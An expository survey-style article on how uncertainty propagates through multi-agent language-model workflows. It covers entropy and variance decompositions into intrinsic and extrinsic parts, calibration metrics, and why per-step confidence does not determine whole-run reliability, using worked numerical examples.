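# How uncertainty propagates through multi-agent language-model workflows

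## Uncertainty in a workflow of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as searching the web, running code or writing a reply. A workflow divides a task among several agents, or among several steps of one agent, so that later steps use earlier outputs. Uncertainty propagation is how doubt about an early output affects the outputs that depend on it. An agent may pass on a number or a sentence without indicating how uncertain that output is, and the next agent then treats it as a fact.

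*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term cascading failure for early errors that compound as weakly supported results enter a system's memory, are passed to its tools or justify later decisions. The survey distinguishes propagation from estimation (producing a measure of uncertainty), calibration (correcting the measure against actual outcomes) and communication (making it understandable to people). Research on uncertainty in agents is recent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, assembled a core set of 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and found almost nothing about agents before 2024.

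### A three-agent example

Suppose a user asks for the revenue per employee of a company's software division, which employs 2,000 people. The annual report lists revenue of €480 million for the whole company and €400 million for the division, and a search agent returns the company figure by mistake. An analyst agent divides that figure by 2,000, and a writer agent reports without qualification that the division earned €240,000 per employee, when the correct figure is €200,000.

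A run is one complete execution of the workflow, from the request to the writer's paragraph. The run in this example has two hand-offs, one from the search agent to the analyst and one from the analyst to the writer. The search agent is upstream of the analyst and the writer, which are downstream of it.

An execution graph is a diagram of a run. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws one node for each output and an arrow from each output to every later output that used it. The example gives a chain of three nodes. If the writer also read the search agent's figure directly, another arrow would give the writer's node two parents. When agents talk back and forth, Liu and colleagues add a new node for each message, so arrows always point forward in time and the graph has no loops.

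If the search agent's output is fixed at €480 million and the analyst runs ten times, it answers €240,000 every time, because division leaves little room for variation. The analyst's intrinsic uncertainty is what remains once all earlier outputs are fixed, and here it is close to zero. If the whole workflow runs ten times from the start, the search agent might return €480 million in six runs and €400 million in four. The analyst would then answer €240,000 six times and €200,000 four times, even though its arithmetic is as steady as before. This added spread is extrinsic uncertainty, which arises because earlier outputs could have been different. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty of each step in this way and observes that methods built for single answers capture only the intrinsic part.

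Neither quantity is a probability of error. If the search agent picked the wrong figure, €480 million, in all ten runs, the analyst's extrinsic uncertainty would be zero, but its answer would still be wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate two chances of error. Local uncertainty is the estimated chance that a node introduces an error of its own, and propagated uncertainty is the estimated chance that its output is wrong for any reason, including inherited errors. The analyst's local uncertainty is tiny, but if it always accepts the figure it receives, its propagated uncertainty is at least as large as the search agent's.

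### Two meanings of a correct step

The analyst's calculation was correct given its inputs, since 480 million divided by 2,000 is 240,000, but the result was wrong because the business division did not earn that much per employee. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will pass the step however many times they repeat the check, because finding the mistake requires reopening the annual report.

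*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) uses this distinction to classify the steps in solutions to mathematical problems. A step contains a native error if it has a fault of its own, such as a miscalculation. It is an accumulation error if it is logically valid but at least one of its premises is wrong, as with the analyst's division. A step is labelled correct only if it is valid and all its premises are correct. Earlier work mostly discarded everything after the first mistake, so it did not distinguish native errors from accumulation errors in later steps.

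In this procedure, a language model first identifies the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks each step alone for miscalculations and with its premises for logical errors. A search through the graph linking steps to their premises finds steps that are correct in themselves but depend on faulty ones. Checking steps against only their premises raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

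The same pattern appears outside mathematics. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) has a separate label for a correct conclusion from false premises. *THOR* (2026) deals with questions that take several linked look-ups. It describes a run that confuses a book's author with someone connected to a film at the first look-up and then reasons consistently from that mistake. Consistency between steps is weak evidence of truth, because steps that share a wrong premise will agree with one another.

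### Measuring the uncertainty of a single answer

Most estimates of uncertainty in a workflow start from measures that researchers designed for a single question and answer. The measure that takes the least computation uses token probabilities. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but it also makes long answers score worse just because they are long. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, while twenty give 0.12. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the probabilities over the length of the answer. Lin and colleagues note that this reduces the bias but does not remove it. The measure needs no extra text from the model, but it does need access to the probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) says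 that most leading models do not consistently provide them.

Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how much the answers vary. Entropy puts a number on the spread. If a share $p_k$ of the samples gives answer $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two answers has 1 bit. The search agent's six-to-four split has 0.97 bits.

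The entropy of raw text mixes uncertainty about the answer with variation in wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If ten samples were split four, three and three among these phrasings, the entropy of the strings would be 1.57 bits, although every sample gave the same answer. Semantic entropy is calculated over groups of samples with the same meaning, so here it would be zero. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, which Farquhar and colleagues tested with another language model or a smaller tool for detecting entailment. One version of the method counts the samples in each group and so needs no token probabilities.

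Semantic entropy requires repeated sampling. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples for each question, and comparing their meanings takes further computation. In a workflow of three agents, ten samples per agent means thirty outputs instead of three, and Oh and colleagues consider sampling infeasible for agents that work through long tasks. The grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' cases, it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and so reported uncertainty that didn't matter. Semantic entropy also detects only variation between answers, so a model that has learned a false claim and repeats it in every sample gets a score of zero.

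Finally, one can ask the model how sure it is. This needs no special access to the model and only a few extra tokens, which makes it appealing for agents, but it lacks a theory of why stated confidence should match the likelihood that an answer is correct. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback makes models overstate their confidence more, and Oh and colleagues write that stated confidence becomes inflated and less reliable as an agent's record of past messages grows.

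Each of these measures returns a single number, which can be high for reasons unrelated to error. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A well-informed model may alternate between the two right answers, and a measure of spread will count this as uncertainty. An upstream agent choosing freely among several good options would produce the same false alarm.

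### Calibration, AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio

How good an uncertainty score is depends on its intended use. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so about 80 of 100 claims made at 80% confidence should be right. The standard measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. If 35 of 50 answers at 90% confidence are right, and 30 of 50 at 60% are right, the gaps are 20 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 10 points. The result depends partly on how many bins the evaluator chooses.

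A calibrated score may not help in deciding which answers to check. An agent that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all have the same score.

Calibration also depends on how the evaluator defines "correct". If the analyst states 99% confidence in its divisions and 99% of them are arithmetically right, it is well calibrated about its own step. But if a search agent often gives it the wrong figure, the analyst is badly overconfident when the same statements are scored against the facts. Lin and colleagues point out that calibration at a step is meaningful only once someone has chosen what counts as success at that step.

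AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures only how well uncertainty scores rank outputs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong output has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right output, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC the same. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping, over 30 combinations of tasks and models. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old.

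The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, asks how far the score helps someone who is prepared to throw outputs away. Discard the most uncertain output first, then the next, and record the accuracy of what remains. With the five outputs above, the record looks like this:

| Outputs discarded | Accuracy of the rest, by score | In the ideal order | At random (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
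| 1 | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The PRR divides the score's total gain over random discarding by the gain of the ideal order:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $A$ is the area under a curve of retained accuracy. Adding up the rows gives roughly 1.02 divided by 1.35, or 0.75. Zero is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

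Papers differ in what share of outputs they discard when calculating the PRR. Goloburda and colleagues stop after discarding 75%, whereas *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%, since few users would discard more. In the small example, stopping after two discards lowers the PRR from 0.75 to 0.39, so values from different papers may not be comparable even when they use the same formula.

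Goloburda and colleagues used PRR to test how well 16 uncertainty measures work under different reasons for doubt. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. They tested five models, and the largest open model they named has 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the five, every measure did worse once the test went beyond questions with a single right answer. The PRR of stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 on questions with a single right answer to 0.262 on those with several acceptable answers. The PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429.

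### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

An older division, common throughout machine learning, sorts uncertainty by whether anyone can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the task itself, which more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, which more data or a better model could cure. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and model parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training sets inside the model, the usual formula is

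$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x).$$

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty and is the average entropy that remains once the parameters are fixed. The last term represents epistemic uncertainty and is a mutual information, which is how much knowing the parameters would reduce the entropy of the answer. It is large when plausible parameter settings give different answers.

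The division into intrinsic and extrinsic uncertainty has a similar mathematical form to the division into ignorance and ambiguity, but it holds earlier outputs fixed instead of parameters. Both intrinsic and extrinsic uncertainty can include ignorance and ambiguity. For example, the search agent may have been uncertain because the report was hard to read, which is ignorance, or because the user never made clear whether "revenue" meant the company's or the division's, which is ambiguity. In either case, the analyst's uncertainty is extrinsic. Duan and colleagues liken extrinsic uncertainty to knowledge uncertainty because learning the earlier outputs reduces it. The comparison is fair in that respect, but learning which figure the search agent returned doesn't establish whether the figure was right.

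The older formula is also hard to apply in practice. It measures epistemic uncertainty by how much different parameter settings disagree, but a deployed language model has only one setting. The epistemic term is therefore zero, and, as Lin and colleagues explain, all the uncertainty counts as noise even where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Researchers use substitutes, such as training several variants of part of the model.

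Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the aleatoric and epistemic categories fit agents poorly. One reason is that the definitions of each category conflict. Suppose a learner has only two models of an event left, one in which it is certain to happen and one in which it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but near zero if it means the number of models remaining. Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. When a straight line fits curved data badly, some authors call the leftover error irreducible because no straight line would do better, while others call it reducible because a curve would. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between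 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates carried almost the same information.

The argument most relevant to workflows is that an agent's uncertainty can seem to change category during a conversation. At any fixed point, the agent can do no better with the information it has, so its uncertainty looks aleatoric. But it could ask the user a question or search again, which makes the same uncertainty look epistemic. When it stops asking, the uncertainty looks aleatoric again. Following earlier work in engineering, Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label is a subjective choice that reflects which uncertainty a modeller intends to reduce. Instead of the two categories, they propose research on information missing from the user's request, follow-up questions that would supply it, and answers that explain in words which possibilities remain open and why.

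Their case against a clean separation is strong, but the terms may still be useful. They accept that the terms have a role in training and in choosing which new data to collect. Lin and colleagues keep the distinction because the remedies differ: asking the user when a request is ambiguous, and searching when a fact is missing. Goloburda and colleagues also sort their questions by remedy, but they find that ambiguity fits neither old category well because a clarification can remove it.

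Kirchhof and colleagues also concede that, while explanations in words suit human readers, a well-calibrated number is preferable when the recipient is another automated system, because a program can compare it with a threshold. The analyst in the example is such a recipient. A low enough confidence score on the €480 million could have sent the search agent back to the annual report before any division took place.

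## How the total uncertainty of a step splits into intrinsic and extrinsic parts

The analyst's answers varied across ten runs of the whole workflow but not across ten runs of the analyst alone. The difference in spread is the extrinsic uncertainty, and Duan and colleagues give a formula for it that covers any number of earlier steps. The formula is correct for a single step, but their proof contains an error where it adds the steps of a run together.

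### The entropy decomposition

Let $x$ be the user's request, $y_1, \dots, y_t$ the outputs of the first $t$ steps, and $y_{<t}$ all the outputs before step $t$. The probability of a whole sequence is a product in which each output depends on the ones before it:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\, p(y_2 \mid y_1, x) \cdots p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

To find the probability of the output at step $t$ alone, one adds up everything that could have come before it:

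$$p(y_t \mid x) = \sum_{y_{<t}} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\, p(y_{<t} \mid x).$$

The entropy of this mixture, $H(y_t \mid x)$, is the total uncertainty of the step, and rerunning the whole workflow many times would give an estimate of it. The conditional entropy $H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the spread that remains at step $t$ with the earlier outputs held fixed, averaged over the earlier outputs that the workflow tends to produce. Mutual information is defined as the difference between the two, so

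$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + I(y_t; y_{<t} \mid x).$$

The first term on the right is the intrinsic uncertainty and the last is the extrinsic uncertainty. Since the equation only rearranges a definition, it requires no assumptions about how the agents work. Neither term can be negative, and the extrinsic term, which comes from the earlier outputs, can't exceed their entropy.

Duan and colleagues reach the same result by separating out one earlier output at a time, starting with the most recent. For the third step of a run this gives

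$$H(y_3 \mid x) = H(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2, x) + I(y_3; y_1 \mid y_2, x) + I(y_3; y_2 \mid x).$$

The two mutual-information terms depend on the order in which the steps are taken, so they can't show which step introduced the uncertainty. In the revenue example, the search agent's six-to-four split, which has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, passes unchanged through the analyst to the writer. The formula above assigns all 0.97 bits of the writer's extrinsic uncertainty to the analyst and none to the search agent, because the search agent's figure adds no information once the analyst's answer is known. Taking the steps in the opposite order would assign all of it to the search agent. Only the sum of the terms is the same in both orders.

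Calculating the terms exactly also takes a lot of computation. The link between two distant steps depends on every path between them. Duan and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps in between, so they estimate the terms from sampled runs instead. With ten possible outputs per step and four intermediate steps, for example, there are 10,000 paths.

### A two-step example

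Suppose an upstream agent chooses source A in 70% of runs and source B in the rest. A downstream agent reads the chosen source and answers a yes-or-no question. It answers yes with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B, so its overall probability of answering yes is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

| | Chance of yes | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Variance (yes = 1, no = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A (70% of runs) | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.090 |
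| After B (30% of runs) | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.160 |
| Intrinsic: weighted average of the rows above | | 0.545 | 0.111 |
| Total: all runs together | 0.69 | 0.893 | 0.214 |
| Extrinsic: total minus intrinsic | | 0.348 | 0.103 |

About 39% of the downstream agent's total entropy therefore comes from the upstream choice of source.

A monitor that watches only the downstream agent cannot measure the step's total uncertainty. In a run where the upstream agent picked A, repeated sampling of the downstream step gives 0.469 bits, about half the total of 0.893. Calculating the total also requires the upstream probabilities and how the downstream agent would have answered if the upstream agent had picked B. A hand-off that passed on "A, 70% confident" would supply only the upstream probability.

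*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that any component that receives only an upstream decision receives a consequence of the uncertainty but not the uncertainty itself. The downstream agent may later notice that source A looks weak, but this is a new estimate from the evidence at hand and doesn't recover the alternatives that were open when the upstream agent chose.

The reading of 0.469 bits is still correct if we assume that A is the right source. It misleads only when nobody has checked that assumption. Once someone has confirmed it, the possibility of B no longer matters and 0.469 is the number to use.

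A local reading can also overstate a step's total uncertainty, because fixing the earlier outputs lowers entropy on average but not in every run. Suppose the upstream agent picks B in only 10% of runs, and the downstream agent always says yes after A but is evenly split between yes and no after B. The downstream step's total entropy is 0.286 bits, but a monitor that samples the step after B measures 1 bit.

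### The variance decomposition

Outputs that are numbers allow a similar split of the variance, known as the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_t \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_t \mid y_{<t}, x]\big).$$

The intrinsic part is the expected variance, the average spread that remains once the earlier outputs are fixed. The extrinsic part is the variance of the expectations, which measures how far the average answer moves when the earlier outputs change. In the two-step example, these are 0.111 and 0.103. The extrinsic share is 48% by variance but 39% by entropy, so the percentage of an agent's uncertainty that is inherited means little without the measure used to calculate it.

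Variance, unlike entropy, reflects how far apart the possible answers are, which people usually need to know to decide whether an error matters. The analyst in the revenue example answers €240,000 in 60% of runs and €200,000 in 40%. All of the variance is extrinsic, and the standard deviation is about €19,600. If the two answers had differed by only €4, the standard deviation would have been about €2, but the entropy would still have been 0.97 bits.

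But variance only works for numbers, and it can miss a dependence that changes the spread of the answers without changing their average. Suppose an upstream agent chooses at random between a cautious forecasting method and a bold one. With the cautious method, the downstream agent always forecasts no change. With the bold one, it forecasts a rise or a fall of 1% with equal probability. The average forecast is zero with either method, so the extrinsic variance is zero, but the entropy decomposition gives 1 bit of extrinsic uncertainty. Yes-or-no answers don't have this problem, because their average determines their spread.

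### Adding up the steps of a run

The uncertainty of a whole run is the entropy of the complete sequence of outputs. The chain rule of entropy gives it as

$$H(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Every term on the right is an intrinsic uncertainty. The extrinsic terms are absent because they describe variation that the terms for earlier steps already include.

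In the two-step example, the upstream choice has an entropy of 0.881 bits and the downstream step has an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.545 bits, so the whole run has an entropy of 1.426 bits. The four possible runs have probabilities of 63% (A then yes), 7% (A then no), 6% (B then yes) and 24% (B then no), and the entropy of this distribution is also 1.426 bits. Adding the two steps' separate entropies, 0.881 and 0.893 bits, gives 1.774 bits, which is higher by the extrinsic 0.348 bits because the sum includes that shared part twice.

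Duan and colleagues make this mistake in the proof of their Theorem 1, which is meant to show that their estimator converges on the entropy of the run. For each step, the estimator adds the intrinsic and extrinsic parts, so its expected value is the step's total uncertainty $H(y_t \mid x)$. In Equation 16 of their appendix, they then add up these totals and set the sum equal to the entropy of the whole decision process. The two are equal only if the steps are independent, in which case there would be no extrinsic uncertainty to estimate.

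Summing the agents' separate entropies can greatly overstate the run's uncertainty. In the revenue example, only the search agent's choice varies, so the entropy of the run is 0.97 bits. The sum of the separate entropies is 2.91 bits, because the analyst and the writer each repeat the same variation. With ten agents in a row that all pass the figure on, the sum would be 9.7 bits, even though the run would still contain only one uncertain choice.

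No corrected version seems to have appeared. Drexel University's research repository still lists Duan and colleagues' paper as a preprint dated 20 June 2025.

The split for each step still holds, because it doesn't depend on Theorem 1. It is also enough for a user who cares only about the final output, because that user needs only the total uncertainty of the last step. This can be much lower than the entropy of the run. For example, if the search agent can find the right figure in either of two places and the writer reports the same sentence both times, the variation in where the figure is found adds to the run's entropy without making the final output less certain.

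One could also defend the summed score as a rule of thumb, because it gives more weight to a doubt that affects ten later steps than to one that affects none, which may help rank runs by risk. Duan and colleagues report that it predicted failure better than simpler scores in most of their tests, and a score can do that without being an entropy. But it should not be read as the number of bits of uncertainty in a run, and comparisons between runs of different lengths need particular care.

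### Dependence is not error

In the two-step example, the downstream agent is wrong in 31% of runs if the right answer is yes and in 69% if it is no. The total, intrinsic and extrinsic uncertainties are the same in both cases, because entropy depends on the probabilities of the answers, not on which one is correct.

Mutual information can therefore fall as errors become more common, which limits its use as a warning signal. Suppose an upstream agent gives either the correct answer or one particular wrong answer, and a downstream agent always copies that answer. The downstream agent's extrinsic uncertainty is 0.469 bits if the upstream agent is wrong in 10% of runs, 1 bit if it is wrong in half of them, and 0.469 bits again if it is wrong in 90%. If every run is wrong, the extrinsic uncertainty is zero.

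Such consistent mistakes can come from a badly worded instruction as well as from a false claim that the model has learned. The instruction may send the search agent to the wrong line of the annual report every time. A developer can also make mistakes consistent by accident, because language models usually have a setting for how randomly they choose each token. Turning the randomness off upstream would bring the extrinsic uncertainty downstream close to zero without making any answer more accurate.

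Extrinsic uncertainty can also be a false alarm, appearing even when every run is correct. Suppose the search agent finds the correct €400 million equally often in the main text of the annual report and in an appendix, and the analyst cites whichever page it received. If the page number counts as part of the output, the analyst's output has 1 bit of extrinsic uncertainty. Grouping outputs by meaning would remove this false alarm if the grouping ignored the citation.

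Lin and colleagues likewise warn that a sum of entropies does not estimate the chance that a run succeeds. Extrinsic uncertainty is better understood as an estimate of how much the downstream answer would change if the upstream work were redone. A high value is a reason to check the upstream output, but a low value is little reassurance without separate evidence that the output is right. Liu and colleagues and *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead model the risk of error directly.

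### Replies from tools and users

Duan and colleagues' formula includes the agent's decisions but has no term for the replies the agent gets from the outside world. This amounts to assuming that the request and the earlier decisions fully determine each reply. That may be reasonable for a calculator or an unchanging file, but a search engine can return different results for the same query, and two users can answer the same question differently.

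When replies vary, the formula puts their randomness in the wrong place. Let $o_{<t}$ stand for the replies received before step $t$. The supposedly intrinsic term then splits again:

$$H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, o_{<t}, x) + I(y_t; o_{<t} \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Suppose the search agent always sends the same query, but the search engine puts a page with the company's revenue first in six runs out of ten and a page with the division's revenue first in the other four. If the agent copies the figure from the top result, the formula gives the copying step 0.97 bits of intrinsic uncertainty. But that uncertainty comes from the search engine, so sampling the step repeatedly with the same search results would show no variation.

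Oh and colleagues include these replies in a more general formulation, which they first released in February 2026 and published in a conference volume that July. They describe a run as a series of turns with three elements:

- the action $A_i$ is what the agent does at turn $i$, such as asking a question or calling a tool;
- the observation $O_i$ is the reply from a tool or the user;
- the environment state $E_i$ consists of the record of the conversation so far and the contents of any database, which the agent can see only through its tools.

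Each action depends on the previous state and observation, and each observation depends on the current action and state. A fixed rule updates the state, so the state adds no randomness of its own. If $U$ is an uncertainty measure such as entropy, the total for a run is

$$U(\text{run}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\, U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i) \,\big].$$

Here $E_0$ is the task specification and $O_0$ is the user's first request, so uncertainty can enter a run before the agent acts. With entropy as the measure, each term is conditional on what came before it, so the sum is the entropy of the whole run and counts shared variation only once. In the search-engine example, the 0.97 bits would appear in the observation term. Lin and colleagues likewise point out that a sum over actions is not valid if it leaves out observations.

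Many earlier methods are special cases or lower bounds of this total. Some keep only the most uncertain step, and others take a weighted average over the steps. In the two-step example, the largest term is 0.881 bits and the plain average is 0.713 bits, while the total for the run is 1.426 bits. Most of these methods also leave out the ambiguity of the user's request.

The observation term is hard to estimate because the agent's model has no direct access to the probabilities of what a person or a database will return. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. They compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the customer's messages and found marked differences. An agent therefore cannot simply use the probability its own model assigns to a reply to estimate the reply's uncertainty.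 A separate model trained or prompted to imitate the environment might do better, and Oh and colleagues report some promising results with a language model in that role.

### Interaction that lowers uncertainty

An agent that is unsure what the user wants can reduce that uncertainty by asking. Oh and colleagues argue that most methods for multi-step runs miss this, because they let every step add to the total and treat uncertainty as only passing forward. Oh and colleagues want a measure that also goes down when the agent obtains useful information.

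In a small pilot study on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, a simple average of the uncertainty of the agent's actions did not clearly separate successful runs from failed ones as the conversations went on. In the telecommunications tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. Although the study covered only two models, its results are a reason not to treat an agent's growing confidence as a sign of progress.

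Part of the problem is entropy itself, since the entropy of a run can't fall as the run gets longer. Suppose a user who asks about "revenue" is equally likely to mean the company's or the division's. One agent always assumes the company's and answers at once. Another always asks which the user means and follows the reply. After the request, the agent that guesses adds no entropy to the run and is wrong half the time. The agent that asks adds 1 bit, because the two replies are equally likely, and is always right. Asking removes the uncertainty about what the user wants but makes the record of the run less predictable. The more successful agent therefore has the higher entropy, which conflicts with Oh and colleagues' own requirement that a good measure should on average be lower for runs that succeed.

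Their proposed remedy changes the contribution of certain turns from positive to negative. It applies when an action is both interactive, meaning that it seeks information from a user or tool, and evidential, meaning that it is consistent with the known facts. Looking up a reservation or asking a traveller for a preference can qualify, while planning silently or changing a booking cannot. Such a turn contributes

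$$-\,I(O_i; O_0 \mid E_i \setminus O_0),$$

which is minus the information that the reply gives about the user's first request, with the rest of the conversation held fixed. All other turns add their action and observation uncertainties as before. Oh and colleagues show that the resulting score is a lower bound on the total uncertainty of the run.

This version has two problems. Taken literally, the formula measures information about the request rather than about what the user meant by it. If both kinds of user type the same words, the reply "the division" carries no information about those words, so the agent that asks gets the same score as the agent that guesses. Measuring information about the user's intention would solve this, but nobody observes the intention directly. The score also needs a classifier that can tell which actions rest on evidence. That classifier must already recognise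 fabricated claims, which are a large part of what people want an uncertainty score to detect.

Oh and colleagues present the method as a prototype, and their experiments cover existing measures rather than the method itself. The method was the main subject of the February version, but after feedback from other researchers they moved it to an appendix and broadened the paper.

The formulation also deals with a single agent. Oh and colleagues say that it extends naturally to several agents with a shared environment state, but leave that extension to future work. For many workflows, the extension would need to change the assumption that an agent can read the full record of the conversation. The analyst in the revenue example, for instance, receives only a figure. Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that the formulation may not suit settings where tools or users give unreliable or deliberately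 misleading replies. Such a reply can make an agent more certain but less accurate, and subtracting the information it contains would then make the score worse.

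## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole run

Entropy measures how much outputs vary, but people who rely on a workflow usually want to know how likely its answer is to be right. A common rule estimates this by multiplying the chances that each step is right. If each of 20 steps is right 95% of the time, the rule gives the whole run a 36% chance of being right (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, the estimate falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

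The rule has been popular since at least 2023. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes a version for single tokens to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, who argued that long outputs are bound to go wrong. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to workflows and gets a 37% success rate for 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the two assumptions behind the rule. The first is that errors are independent, meaning a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. This is hard to defend in a workflow, where later steps use earlier outputs. The second is that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right, which isn't true when an agent notices a mistake and repairs it.

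### A counterexample with two steps

Suppose a run has two steps and succeeds only if both are right. Each step is right 80% of the time, and the agent reports 80% confidence at each one, so both steps are perfectly calibrated. The success rate of the run still depends on how the errors fall:

| Errors at the two steps | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 80% | 0% | 20% |
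| Are independent | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Never coincide | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The product of the two confidences is 64% in every row, so calibrated confidence in each step does not determine how reliable the run is. Lin and colleagues prove the same point with two steps that depend on one coin toss. Each step is right half the time, so the product is 25%. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

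For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both are right is

$$R = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both rates at 80% this is 0.64 + 0.16ρ. Positive correlation makes the product too pessimistic because it packs the errors into fewer runs. In every row of the table, the average run has 0.4 errors. If the errors coincide, they spoil 20% of runs, and if they never coincide they spoil 40%, since one error is enough to ruin a run.

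Errors at different steps can be correlated even when no step influences another. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with every step right, and half are harder, with each step right 90% of the time. Average step accuracy is 95%, and errors are independent within each kind of task. Over 20 steps, the easy tasks always succeed and the harder ones succeed 12% of the time, so the overall success rate is 56%. Applying the product rule to the average accuracy gives only 36%.

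### The composition result

Let $q_k$ be the chance that step $k$ is right given that all earlier steps were right. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all $T$ steps are right is exactly $R = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T$, however the steps depend on each other. The common rule instead uses $p_k$, the accuracy of step $k$ averaged over all runs, including those that had gone wrong before that step.

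In their Proposition 2, Lin and colleagues work out how much this substitution matters. Replacing each $q$ with the corresponding $p$, one step at a time, gives

$$R - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \sum_{k=2}^{T} \Big(\prod_{t<k} q_t\Big)(q_k - p_k)\Big(\prod_{t>k} p_t\Big).$$

The factors around each difference are at most 1, so the gap is no larger than the sum of the differences $|q_k - p_k|$. Each difference depends on a correlation:

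$$q_k - p_k = \rho_k\,\sigma_k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}.$$

Here $R_{k-1}$ is the chance that the first $k-1$ steps are all correct, $\sigma_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$ is the standard deviation of the outcome of step $k$ (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between step $k$ being correct and all earlier steps being correct. In the two-step example where the errors coincide, $q_2 - p_2$ is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the bound is 0.2. The actual gap is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

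The square root containing $R_{k-1}$ grows from 0.33 when 90% of runs are still free of errors to 2 when only 20% are, so the same correlation produces a larger gap late in a run. In an example with 20 steps and $q = 0.9$ throughout, the bound exceeds 1, and is therefore useless, once the correlations reach about 0.13. Later steps also have less data for estimating $q_k$, because only runs that are still free of errors can be used. At $q = 0.9$, 1,000 recorded runs leave about 135 for the twentieth step.

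### Errors that cause further errors

In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but on only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the product rule predicts 33.0%. The paper suggests that this gap may arise because one mistake leads to others. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) likewise says that clustered errors can push success below the product rule's prediction.

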